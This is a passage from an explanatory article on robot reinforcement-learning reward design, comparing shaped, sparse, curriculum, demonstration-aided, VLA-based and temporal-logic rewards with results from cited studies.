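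In the *finger-spin* task, a simulated finger must keep an object spinning. With a penalty weight of 0.5, SAC averaged −118 over four seeds without the curriculum and 545 with it. TD3 went from −80 to 501. The −80 is almost exactly what a policy that outputs no movement would score, because TD3 adds random noise to each of the finger's two commands during training, and the penalty for that noise alone comes to about 80 over 1,000 steps.

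The curriculum made little difference when the penalty wasn't what prevented learning. TD3 could not learn to steer a simulated fish to a target, scoring −824 without the curriculum and −837 with it.

In a later study, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, added four ManiSkill tasks for a robot arm, with penalties for jerky, forceful and abruptly changing movement. The full reward was $(1-w)$ times the task reward plus $w$ times the penalties. They used three seeds and combined the results for both algorithms:

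| Tasks | Penalty weight $w$ | Success without curriculum | Success with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ManiSkill tasks | 0.25 | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Four ManiSkill tasks | 0.75 | near 0% | near 0% |
| Mobile robot | average over 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The curriculum's effect varied between tasks. It raised SAC's average reward from 0 to 0.29 when the arm had to pull a cube closer with a tool, but the average fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37, when the arm pulled the cube directly.

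A curriculum also requires deciding when to introduce the penalties. In five of the tasks, Freitag and colleagues tried switching after 250,000, 500,000 or a million of the two million steps, or automatically when progress levelled off. Only the earliest switch did noticeably worse, and it still beat training on the full reward throughout. But they cite an earlier study of truck driving in which a three-stage curriculum was largely ineffective.

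A curriculum can't fix a reward function that gives more reward for failing than for succeeding. In one version of the mobile robot's reward, the second phase cut the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 5. The robot could then get more reward by ignoring the goal and driving smoothly. The same thing may have happened in the ManiSkill tasks at a weight of 0.75, where even the curriculum failed. Comparing the total reward for a successful attempt with the total for staying still would show whether staying still had become the better policy.

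### When the settings are at fault

Training can fail because of the algorithm's settings, even when the reward needs no change. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of four algorithms on physical robots. Each algorithm ran with 30 random combinations of settings on two reaching tasks. With the same reward, the results ranged from effective reaching to no learning. The settings often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The whole benchmark took more than 450 runs and 950 robot hours.

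Those algorithms are now old, but newer ones can fail for the same reason. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Each robot started with a policy trained in simulation and continued learning in the real world with SAC.

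SAC trains one neural network, the *critic*, to estimate future reward and another, the *actor*, to choose actions with high estimates. A critic trained in simulation makes mistakes on a real robot. If the actor immediately adapts to those mistaken estimates, the robot performs worse and collects poorer data, which leads to further mistakes.

None of the three robots improved when the actor changed after every critic update and both networks learned at the same rate. They all improved once the actor changed only after every 20 critic updates, and by smaller amounts. With these changes, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training.

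Some tasks are less sensitive. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two very different algorithms. Its reward was just the distance it had moved in the desired direction since the previous step, counted as negative if it moved backwards.

It is hard to know in advance which setting to change. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that one setting usually accounted for most of the variation in results, but not always the same one. For two of the algorithms, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon (the number of future actions the policy handles at once) mattered more on several tasks. These algorithms learn from recorded data, so the finding may not fully apply to robots that learn by trial and error.

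### What a failed run proves

A failed run shows only that a particular combination of reward, learning set-up and budget didn't work, so a shaped reward may still work for the task. In the brick-stacking study, even the sparse reward worked once the researchers changed where episodes started.

If the scripted test shows that a failed policy earns more than any successful attempt could, a longer run or a better algorithm won't help. That result applies only to the reward and discount factor tested, and changing a weight in the reward may be enough to fix the problem.

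This affects how to read comparisons in which training with a hand-written reward never succeeds, such as those with hindsight replay (a method for learning from sparse rewards) or the toast-placing task in research on formal specifications. The failure is evidence against shaping only if the researchers gave the shaped reward a fair chance.

Researchers should report how much they tuned each method. Suppose one in five combinations of settings works. If researchers try 20 combinations for their own method, they have a 99% chance of finding one that works, but if they run the shaped reward once with default settings, it has a 20% chance of working. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) avoided this imbalance by giving each of 21 experiments its own search of 20 completed trials over the same ranges of settings, for a total of 420 trials before the final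 comparison.

Each method should also get the same number of environment steps, including those spent on rejected rewards. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a language model revised its rewards after short trial runs, which brought the total to as many as 4,500 episodes, compared with 3,000 for methods without revision. A simpler search over several rewards was competitive with the revision method when it had the same number of episodes and language model calls.

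Researchers should report every seed, including the failures, and repeat the reward design as well as the training. On one of the key-and-door puzzles, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards that the language model wrote from the same instructions, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. Running ten seeds with one reward would have measured that reward's success rate very precisely but shown almost nothing about how well the method works. The 12 students' cabinet rewards suggest that rewards designed by people vary widely too.

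Finally, a comparison needs a metric that doesn't favour either reward. Freitag and colleagues scored all their control policies with one fixed penalty weight, whatever weight each had trained with. Even with a fixed metric, a higher score doesn't always mean more success. On the mobile robot in the 2026 study, TD3 earned a slightly higher average reward without the curriculum, partly because it made smaller movements and took longer to finish, but it reached the goal at least as often with the curriculum.

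## Training from a sparse success signal instead

A sparse reward has no weights, stages or length scales to tune, so the designer only has to decide what counts as success. The drawback is the time a robot needs to find its first success by chance.

Suppose an arm moving at random has a one in ten chance of reaching each sub-goal once it has reached the one before. The first success at a one-stage task then takes about 10 episodes, or ten minutes if each episode takes a minute, including the time to put the cube back. With four stages, the chance of success is one in 10,000, so the first success takes about 10,000 episodes, or about a week. The five-stage shelf task would take about ten weeks.

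Rewarding each sub-goal reduces the number of episodes needed. Once the arm reaches the first sub-goal reliably, it needs only about ten more episodes to reach the second by chance, and the same applies to each later sub-goal. In this idealised case, it discovers all four stages in about 40 episodes, plus the time it takes to learn each one. Methods without a shaped reward have to reduce the 10,000 episodes in some other way.

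### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a robot using its failed attempts. When a push moves a cube to the wrong place, the algorithm treats that place as if it had been the target.

Suppose an arm has to push a cube 30 cm to the right, to within 2 cm of a target. The reward is −1 at each step that ends with the cube outside this zone, and 0 otherwise. The arm pushes the cube only 12 cm. The algorithm stores every step in memory with its target, action and reward. It then stores the same steps again with the target moved to 12 cm and the rewards recalculated:

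| Step | Cube's position afterwards | Reward with the target at 30 cm | Reward with the target at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

In the original version, every action gets the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish the ones that helped. After relabelling, the pushes in steps 2 to 4 lead to success. The relabelling is valid because the target affects which actions the arm takes but not how the cube moves, so the same pushes would have taken the cube to 12 cm wherever the target was.

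The policy takes the target as an input, so what it learns about reaching 12 cm partly carries over to 15 or 20 cm. As the arm gets better at moving the cube, its failed attempts end in more places and provide more varied examples. The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or aimed at a different target.

Relabelling also needs failed attempts that achieve something. If the arm never touches the cube, the relabelled target is the place where the cube already was. The reward is then 0 at every step whatever the arm does, so it learns nothing about pushing. Some goals also have no useful substitute. For example, if the goal is to light a lamp, a failed attempt only leaves the lamp unlit.

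Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a puzzle with a row of switches, in which each action flips one switch and the program has to match a target pattern. A standard algorithm could solve the puzzle with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm easily solved it with up to 50 switches, which have about a quadrillion patterns.

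"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a target in the air. DDPG, a standard algorithm at the time, solved none of them from the sparse reward. With hindsight replay, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Training ran for at least 160,000 simulated episodes. The tolerances were generous, at 7 cm for the box and 20 cm for the puck.

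In the pick-and-place task, a gripper moving at random rarely lifts the box, so nearly all the relabelled targets would lie on the table. At first, the researchers could train a policy only by starting half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if they put some of the targets on the table and some in the air.

### The 2017 comparison with shaped rewards

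Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

$$r = \lambda\,|g - x|^p - |g - x'|^p$$

where $g$ is the target and $x$ and $x'$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward is higher the closer the object is to the target. With $\lambda = 1$, it depends on how much closer the object has just moved. The exponent $p$ sets whether the reward uses the distance or its square.

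None of these rewards taught the arm any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Even the best of them, the negative squared distance, failed. The researchers also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object, without success.

They suggest two reasons. The shaped reward measured something different from success, which depended only on whether the box was within a certain radius of the target at the end. It also penalised the arm for moving the box the wrong way. An arm that can't yet push accurately can avoid that penalty by leaving the box alone, as some of the trained arms did.

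The squared distance also gives the least incentive to move the box closer just when it is about to enter the success zone. With distances in metres, moving the box from 30 cm to 29 cm from the target raises the reward by 0.0059, but moving it from 8 cm to 7 cm raises it by only 0.0015.

Andrychowicz and colleagues searched over several formulas, so the shaped rewards had some chance to work. But none of the formulas had stages, gates or a term for grasping. The paper points out that successful rewards for difficult manipulation were usually more complicated, and cites the brick-stacking reward as an example. The result is evidence against using a generic distance formula for these tasks, but it doesn't show that a carefully staged reward would have failed. The algorithm is also old, and a 2026 comparison of sparse and dense benchmark rewards is more relevant to current practice.

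### Adding demonstrations

People can also demonstrate the task for the robot. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) recorded 100 virtual-reality demonstrations of a simulated arm stacking blocks and combined them with hindsight replay.

At every update, the algorithm learned from 1,024 steps of the robot's own experience and 128 steps from the demonstrations. An extra term pulled the policy towards the demonstrated action, but only where the critic assigned that action a higher value than the policy's own. This filter let the policy improve on clumsy demonstrations. In one version, some episodes started from a state in the middle of a demonstration.

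The first block was already in place, so a tower of four needed three pick-and-place moves. The sparse reward required the whole tower. For taller towers the researchers also used a "step" reward, which rose with each block in its place. The table gives success rates:

| Tower and reward | Copying only | Hindsight replay only | Demonstrations and hindsight replay | The same, with starts from demonstrations |
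|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 65% | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 1% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | not tested | not tested | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks, step | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 blocks, step | not tested | not tested | 49% | 50% |
| 6 blocks, step | not tested | not tested | 4% | 32% |

Demonstrations made the sparse reward usable for two pick-and-place moves in a row. With three moves, the results were much better when the reward also counted the blocks in place, so sub-goals were still needed. The figures for tall towers are rough because the researchers ran only two random seeds for four and five blocks and one for six.

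Even with the step reward, the arm loitered when the researchers removed the term that pulled the policy towards the demonstrations. It added one block to a four-block tower and stopped. Another block would have raised the reward, but trying to place it risked knocking down the ones already there.

Copying the demonstrations first and then switching to reinforcement learning scored 65% on two blocks and 1% on three, the same as copying alone. The copied policy was reasonable but the critic was untrained, so updates based on the critic destroyed what the policy had learned from the demonstrations within the first round of reinforcement learning.

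### Switching from dense to sparse

A dense reward can also guide only the early part of training. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm on a dense reward for a set number of episodes and then switched to a sparse one, a method they called Dense2Sparse. The reward curriculum for penalties uses the opposite order, starting with the task reward and adding terms later.

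They switched because of measurement error. The dense reward used the block's position, which a neural network estimated from a single camera image with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The sparse reward depended on events such as touching the block, which the simulator reported correctly.

In a lifting task, the success rate was 60% with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense one and 99% with the switch. A dense reward based on the block's true position did as well as the switch, which supports the explanation that measurement error lowered the original dense reward's success rate.

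The "sparse" lifting reward was also staged, giving 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. The comparison is therefore between two staged rewards, only one of which included a distance term.

In the reaching task, where the sparse reward was truly sparse, the success rate was 95% with that reward and 100% with the others. The researchers then turned the camera by 5 and 10 degrees without recalibrating it. Success with the sparse reward fell to 50% and 33%, while the switched version stayed at about 100%. An accurate reward was not enough, because the policy was now receiving the wrong position for the block and nothing guided the arm towards it.

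The experiments used three random seeds and no physical robot. The designer still has to write the dense reward and must also choose when to switch.

### A penalty for every step

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what may be the simplest reward. The robot gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. An arm that arrives after 25 steps has a return of −25 and one that takes 50 steps has −50, so the fastest arm gets the highest return. They call this a *minimum-time* task.

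Crashing doesn't improve the arm's return, because only reaching the goal ends an episode. If the arm runs out of time, the researchers move it to a new starting position, keep the same target and continue counting steps. They also subtract from the return the time it would take to move the arm. Suppose the time limit is 100 steps and each restart takes 20. An arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

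They compared three rewards on a simulated arm with two joints, whose fingertip has to reach a target and stay there:

| Reward | At each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding (dense) | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

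All three used SAC with the same settings and 30 runs each. The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward. Learning was slowest and varied most between runs with the minimum-time reward. After training, the order was reversed. The minimum-time policies reached a large target about three times as fast as the others and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target longer.

When scored with the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as policies trained on that reward with a large target, and better with a small one. No policy can outscore the best possible policy for a reward, so the policies trained on the guiding reward must have fallen short of its optimum.

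Part of the advantage may come from the rule for ending episodes. Only the minimum-time policy had to come almost to rest in the target, which is useful practice for staying there. The other policies did badly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to slow down.

#### Predicting success from the first random steps

The minimum-time reward works only if the untrained robot sometimes reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues counted how often a random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps and found that this count predicted how well training would go.

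The count depended strongly on the time limit. A short limit can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded, while a long one lets the robot waste thousands of steps in a corner. The paper therefore recommends tuning the time limit, which is safe here because changing it doesn't change the task.

One rule of thumb is to require at least ten successes in 20,000 steps, which takes about 13 minutes to check on a robot that acts 25 times a second. At that rate, a memory of 100,000 steps contains about 50 successes. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 steps, so about one batch in eight includes a success.

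The rule also shows how far a multi-stage task is from being learnable this way. Its threshold of ten hits in 20,000 steps is one hit every 2,000 steps. If a four-stage task succeeds by chance in one episode out of 10,000, and each episode lasts only 50 steps, a success comes once every 500,000 steps, which is 250 times too rare.

#### Four physical robots

Vasan and colleagues then trained four robots from scratch, using camera images and the minimum-time reward, with five runs on each:

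| Robot | Goal | Random hits in 20,000 steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | About 13 | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 1.1 |
| Create, a mobile robot | Drive to a green sticky note | 18.8 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small mobile robot | Approach its charger and face it | 11 | 4.4 |

All four learned their tasks. The researchers summarise the training time as two to three hours. The hours in the table exclude resets and battery charging. On the two arms, they also trained policies with a dense reward. These were marginally slower and kept contact with the target for less time.

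These are all reaching tasks, in which a robot moves its body or camera towards something. None requires a grasp or a sequence of sub-goals. The experiments also don't test whether a robot below the ten-hit threshold would fail. The Franka arm scored only 7.8 hits with a 30-second time limit, but the researchers chose time limits that met the threshold.

### Starting from a pretrained policy

Since 2025, several groups have used sparse rewards on much harder tasks by starting from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. A VLA learns mainly by copying human demonstrations. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

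A vision-language-action (VLA) model is often unreliable at a new task, but it usually succeeds in some episodes, which removes most of the exploration problem. If it completes each of four stages 80% of the time instead of 10%, it finishes the task in 41% of episodes ($0.8^4$), and the first success takes two or three episodes on average instead of 10,000. The algorithm then has plenty of successes and failures to compare from the first hour.

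The robot also has far fewer possible movements to search. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) keep the VLA fixed and train a small network to adjust its proposals. Each proposal covers a fifth of a second of movement and consists of 140 numbers, far too many to search at random. The small network receives the proposal as an input and is penalised for straying from it. Xu and colleagues describe the result as "local refinement" of promising behaviour. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change they tested.

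Choosing ten steps at a time also means the robot makes fewer decisions before it reaches the reward. A 20-second insertion phase has 1,000 steps but only 100 decisions. Two methods that chose one step at a time failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable from the same sparse reward.

In 2017, imitation followed by reinforcement learning failed, which shows why the critic also needs initial training. Xu and colleagues first let the vision-language-action (VLA) model attempt the task without any learning, so the critic can learn from real successes and failures before it influences the robot.

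#### Results on physical robots

Amin and colleagues trained their vision-language-action (VLA) model with human corrections and a sparse reward based on the outcome of each attempt. The robot learned to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso, which it did for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

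In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg with a spatula, pocketing a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. The VLA proposes eight short sequences of actions, a second network makes a small edit to each, and the critic picks the best of the 16. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) reports on three two-armed tasks that involve a lot of contact. In the table, "before" means after copying demonstrations of the task but before reinforcement learning:

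| Study | Task | Length | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Eight tasks, average | Roughly 4 to 24 seconds, judging by the training settings | 68% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Inserting a screw | 30 to 120 seconds, with learning only in a phase of 5 to 20 seconds | 20% | 65% |
| *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* | Three two-armed tasks | Not given | 36%, 44% and 12% | 92%, 88% and 38% |

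Dong and colleagues' robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each of eight tasks, after 14 to 35 minutes of practice. A perfect score on one task is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%, but perfect scores on all eight make an overall rate that low unlikely.

Robots can find techniques that nobody demonstrated. Xu and colleagues' robot learned to press an Ethernet plug against a port and wiggle it until it went in. Half of its attempts at this insertion phase were faster than every human demonstration.

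#### How much the pretraining contributes

Dong and colleagues compared their system with HIL-SERL, which trains a small network from scratch with human corrections. With the same training budget as their system, HIL-SERL failed to pick up a cube in all 30 attempts. With more training, it succeeded in 27. More training also raised its successes on the pool shot from 1 to 13. HIL-SERL had done very well in its developers' earlier tests, but those used a much smaller range of starting positions.

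However, in another experiment they ran their system without the pretrained weights, and it still reached 30 out of 30, only more slowly. They ran such tests on only one or two tasks, cube picking and egg flipping, for which they had 10 and 25 demonstrations. On those tasks, the demonstrations and corrections may have been enough to find the first successes. Pretraining may matter more for harder tasks.

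A pretrained policy also has to succeed often enough at the start. When the VLA's success rate was too low, Dong and colleagues trained it on demonstrations until it reached about 40%. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, chose simulated tasks on which their VLA already succeeded about 30% of the time. None of this work tests a task at which the starting policy always fails.

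Korniak and colleagues trained one policy on up to 144 tasks at once, all involving picking up household objects. With enough variety in training, the best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unfamiliar scenes and 39 points with unfamiliar objects. Training on a single task made the policy worse with unfamiliar objects. If gains like these carry over to physical robots, the work an engineer puts into one success check could benefit many tasks, including some that the robot never practised.

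### What people still have to do

A sparse reward needs a reliable way to recognise success. In Xu and colleagues' work, a person labelled every episode, with 400 to 1,000 episodes per task. Dong and colleagues wrote a detector for each task. For scooping candy, the detector uses pixel colours to check whether the raised scoop holds any candy, and then whether the candy has reached the other container. Writing it still involves some of the work of writing a staged reward, because it needs a height threshold, a colour range, the boundaries of a region and conditions that must be met in order.

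Detector errors do more harm when success is rare. Dong and colleagues' detectors were more than 95% accurate. Suppose a detector misclassifies 5% of successes and 5% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 40% of episodes, about 7% of the reported successes are false. If it succeeds in only 1%, about 84% are false, so the robot is mostly rewarded for failures. A good starting policy therefore also makes an imperfect detector usable.

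Researchers often say they use a sparse reward to save labour. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses one "to minimize reward engineering", and Dong and colleagues argue that a sparse reward avoids the burden of shaping. They don't report how long their eight detectors took to write, so the size of the saving is unknown.

Some recent projects still use shaped rewards. *BEE* (2026) uses a sparse reward for charging a phone, hanging up a snack and placing a bowl, but a dense one for aligning a cloth with a target area. The dense reward is the increase in an alignment score computed from camera images. The same software checks whether the cloth overlaps the target enough to count as a success, so the dense reward needed little equipment beyond the success detector.

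A binary outcome also leaves out useful information. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* points out that once a robot succeeds regularly, the label "success" no longer distinguishes quick attempts from slow ones. A penalty for each step would do so. Amin and colleagues do something similar by training their critic to predict how many steps remain until success.

Someone also has to reset the objects used in the task. Dong and colleagues reset the pool table and the light bulbs by hand after each episode, and they name this as a limitation of their system. Published training times usually exclude the time spent on such work. In Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, five minutes of practice data took about 40 minutes to collect.

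The demonstrations also take time. Dong and colleagues recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations for each task, and Xu and colleagues recorded one to ten hours. For the tower of blocks, Nair and colleagues threw away more than half of their recordings because the demonstrator had knocked the tower over.

During training, an operator usually watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. In Xu and colleagues' system, the operator also decides when the difficult phase begins and the learning policy should take control, which is much like choosing a sub-goal. Corrections also complicate the reward. If a robot fumbles a plug and a person then inserts it, the episode ends in success, and a naive algorithm will reinforce the fumble. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* deals with this by applying the outcome only to the parts of the episode that the robot's current policy controlled.

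A robot can learn with fewer corrections if it practices longer. When Dong and colleagues halved the number of corrections or left them out, the robot still succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts, but it needed substantially more practice.

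## Deriving the reward from a formal specification

A success detector for a task with several stages already describes most of the task. If a designer writes that description in a formal language, a program can calculate how close each attempt came to satisfying it and use the result as the reward. In principle, the designer then has no weights to balance.

Researchers write these descriptions in *temporal logics*, languages that software engineers use to state how a program must behave over time.

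### From a formula to a number

Suppose the arm must hold the cube in front of a barcode scanner before putting it on the shelf, and keep it away from a lamp on the way. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) introduced *truncated linear temporal logic* for robot tasks like this. "Truncated" means that a formula applies to a finite trajectory, such as one training episode.

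A formula is built from *predicates*, conditions that compare a measurement with a threshold, such as "the cube is less than 5 cm from the scanner". Operators such as "and" and "eventually" combine predicates into a requirement on the whole trajectory. Every formula also has a *robustness degree*, a number that gives the margin by which the trajectory satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative).

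| Expression | When it is true | Robustness degree |
|---|---|---|
| $x < c$ | The measurement is below the threshold | $c - x$ |
| not A | A is false | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | At least one is true | The larger of the two |
| always A | A is true at every step | The minimum over all steps |
| eventually A | A is true at some step | The maximum over all steps |
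| A until B | B is true at some step, and A at every step before it | First formula below |
| A then B | B is true at some step, and A at one or more steps before it | Second formula below |

$$\rho(A \text{ until } B) = \max_{t}\, \min\Big(\rho_t(B),\; \min_{t'<t} \rho_{t'}(A)\Big)$$

$$\rho(A \text{ then } B) = \max_{t}\, \min\Big(\rho_t(B),\; \max_{t'<t} \rho_{t'}(A)\Big)$$

The last two differ only in the inner operator, which is a minimum for "until" because A must hold at every earlier step, and a maximum for "then" because A need hold only once.

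The scanner task becomes "(at scanner then on shelf) and always clear of lamp". The cube must come within 5 cm of the scanner, then within 5 cm of its spot on the shelf, and stay more than 10 cm from the lamp throughout. Here is a five-step trajectory, with distances in centimetres.

| Step | Distance to scanner, shelf spot, lamp | At scanner | On shelf | Clear of lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 25 | −15 | −35 | 15 |
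| 2 | 8, 30, 18 | −3 | −25 | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 25, 14 | 2 | −20 | 4 |
| 4 | 18, 12, 16 | −13 | −7 | 6 |
| 5 | 27, 2, 22 | −22 | 3 | 12 |

For "at scanner then on shelf", the best step is the last one, where the shelf predicate is 3 and the best earlier value for the scanner is 2. This part of the formula takes the smaller value, 2. "Always clear of lamp" has the value 4, the minimum of the last column. The whole formula takes the smaller of the two parts, which is 2, so the arm did the task with 2 cm to spare.

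If the arm visits the same five positions in reverse order, the result is −20. The two orders receive different rewards without a stored flag because the program evaluates the whole trajectory at once.

Taking the minimum also makes the reward depend on the weakest part of the attempt. If the cube had passed the scanner at 7 cm instead of 3 cm, the result would have been −2, however precisely the arm then placed it on the shelf.

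Even a short formula takes some care to write. An arm that shelves the cube, takes it to the scanner and shelves it again satisfies "at scanner then on shelf". To rule this out, the designer has to add "not on shelf until at scanner".

### One goal, then three in order

Li and colleagues first compared rewards on a simulated three-joint arm that moved in a plane. In one task, the gripper had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order while avoiding three obstacles.

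| Reward | One goal | Three goals in order |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 in an obstacle, 0 elsewhere | 5 for the right order, −5 for the wrong order, −2 in an obstacle, 0 elsewhere |
| Distance | $-c_1 d_g + c_2 \sum d_o$ | $-c_1 d_{\text{next}} + c_2 (d_j + d_k) + c_3 \sum d_o$ |
| Logic | Eventually always at the goal, and always outside the obstacles | Red then green then blue; neither green nor blue until red; no blue until green; no return to a visited goal; always outside the obstacles |

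Here $d_g$ is the distance to the single goal, $d_{\text{next}}$ the distance to the next goal in the sequence, $d_j$ and $d_k$ the distances to the other two, and $d_o$ the distance to an obstacle.

The learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, runs a batch of attempts and shifts the policy towards the ones with the highest reward, limiting the size of each shift. Each update used 20 attempts. The arm made 4,000 attempts at the first task (200 updates, with 200 steps per attempt) and 10,000 at the second (500 updates, with 500 steps per attempt). Li and colleagues chose the weights of the distance reward by grid search and reported the best result. They trained every version with four random seeds.

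On the single goal, the well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the logic reward. On three goals it did much worse, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward. The logic reward gives one number per episode, whereas the other two can give one at every step, so Li and colleagues also trained the arm on those two with a version of the algorithm that uses each step's reward. This helped only slightly.

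The learning curves show robustness for all three rewards, which favours the policy trained on robustness. The paper uses this measure because returns on different scales aren't comparable and a positive robustness guarantees success. But a policy with a higher average robustness can succeed less often. A policy that succeeds nine times with a robustness of 0.1 and fails once with −2 averages −0.11, which is worse than the average of a policy that fails every time with −0.05. The paper gives no success rates for these two tasks.

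The distance reward for three goals also has a fault that no grid search over its weights could remove. Suppose the goals are 1 unit apart and the gripper is about to enter the red one, 0.2 from its centre. The reward is about $-0.2c_1 + 2c_2$, plus the obstacle term. When the gripper enters, green becomes the next goal and the reward falls to about $-c_1 + 1.2c_2$. The drop is $0.8(c_1 + c_2)$, so with any positive weights the arm loses reward by making progress. ManiSkill's developers compensated for a similar drop in their cabinet reward by adding a constant to the next stage, but the distance reward has no such constant.

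The logic reward doesn't drop at that point because it still counts the gripper's closest approach to red after the gripper moves on. The designer gets this advantage without having to think of it. But the experiment compares the logic reward with a distance reward that lacks a standard feature of staged rewards, so it provides little evidence of how a well-designed staged reward would have done.

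### Toast

In the second experiment, Baxter, a two-armed research robot, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster, learning both how to reach the slot and when to let go. The specification required it never to hit the table or the toaster, to eventually reach the slot, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open from the next step on.

For comparison, Li and colleagues wrote this reward:

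$$r_t = -c_1 d_{\text{slot}} + c_2 d_{\text{toaster}} - c_3\,|p - p^{*}|$$

The gripper's opening $p$ runs from 0 (closed) to 100. The desired opening $p^{*}$ is 0 until the gripper has come within 3 cm of the slot, and 100 afterwards. They tuned the three weights by hand and reported the best outcome. Training took 80 updates of ten attempts each, or about 80 minutes of movement. They removed the toaster during training so that the arm could pass through the space where it had stood. The arm lost reward in proportion to how far it entered that space.

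The policy trained with the logic reward succeeded in all ten trials. The one trained with the hand-tuned reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

Ten successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so the gap between these two policies is real. It is less clear whether the gap would hold for other policies trained with the same two rewards, since the paper doesn't mention repeated training runs on the robot. It also doesn't report how many weights the researchers tried, only that an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible.

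The hand-tuned reward can discourage the arm from reaching the slot. A closed gripper incurs no penalty until the arm comes within 3 cm of the slot, where the penalty is $100c_3$ per step. Until the arm has learned to open its gripper there, it may get more reward by stopping 4 cm away. A smaller $c_3$ reduces this problem but also weakens the incentive to open the gripper.

The logic reward has a similar problem. An arm that stops just short violates "eventually reach the slot" by a small margin, while one that arrives with a closed gripper violates "keep it open" by a large one. The size of the second violation depends on how the gripper's 0-to-100 scale is weighed against distances, which Li and colleagues set by hand. Suppose the gripper is 20 units from where it should be and the arm is 0.3 metres from the slot. Without rescaling, the minimum of −20 and −0.3 is −20, so the arm gets no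 reward for moving closer until the gripper is within 0.3 units of its target. Dividing the gripper's value by 100 gives −0.2, which makes −0.3 the minimum, so the arm is rewarded for moving closer first. The divisor works much like a weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is sensitive to scaling and suggest automating the normalisation.

The researchers therefore tuned both rewards themselves, though they had invented one of them and wanted it to work. Their result could still be right, but an independent engineer given a month might well have taught the robot to make toast with an ordinary staged reward.

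### Using an automaton to give a reward at every step

Most current algorithms need a reward at every step that depends only on the current state, whereas robustness depends on the whole trajectory. One remedy is to give the policy its recent history as input, but *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out that this becomes intractable for long tasks. With 25 numbers per state and a history of 100 steps, the policy would have 2,500 inputs.

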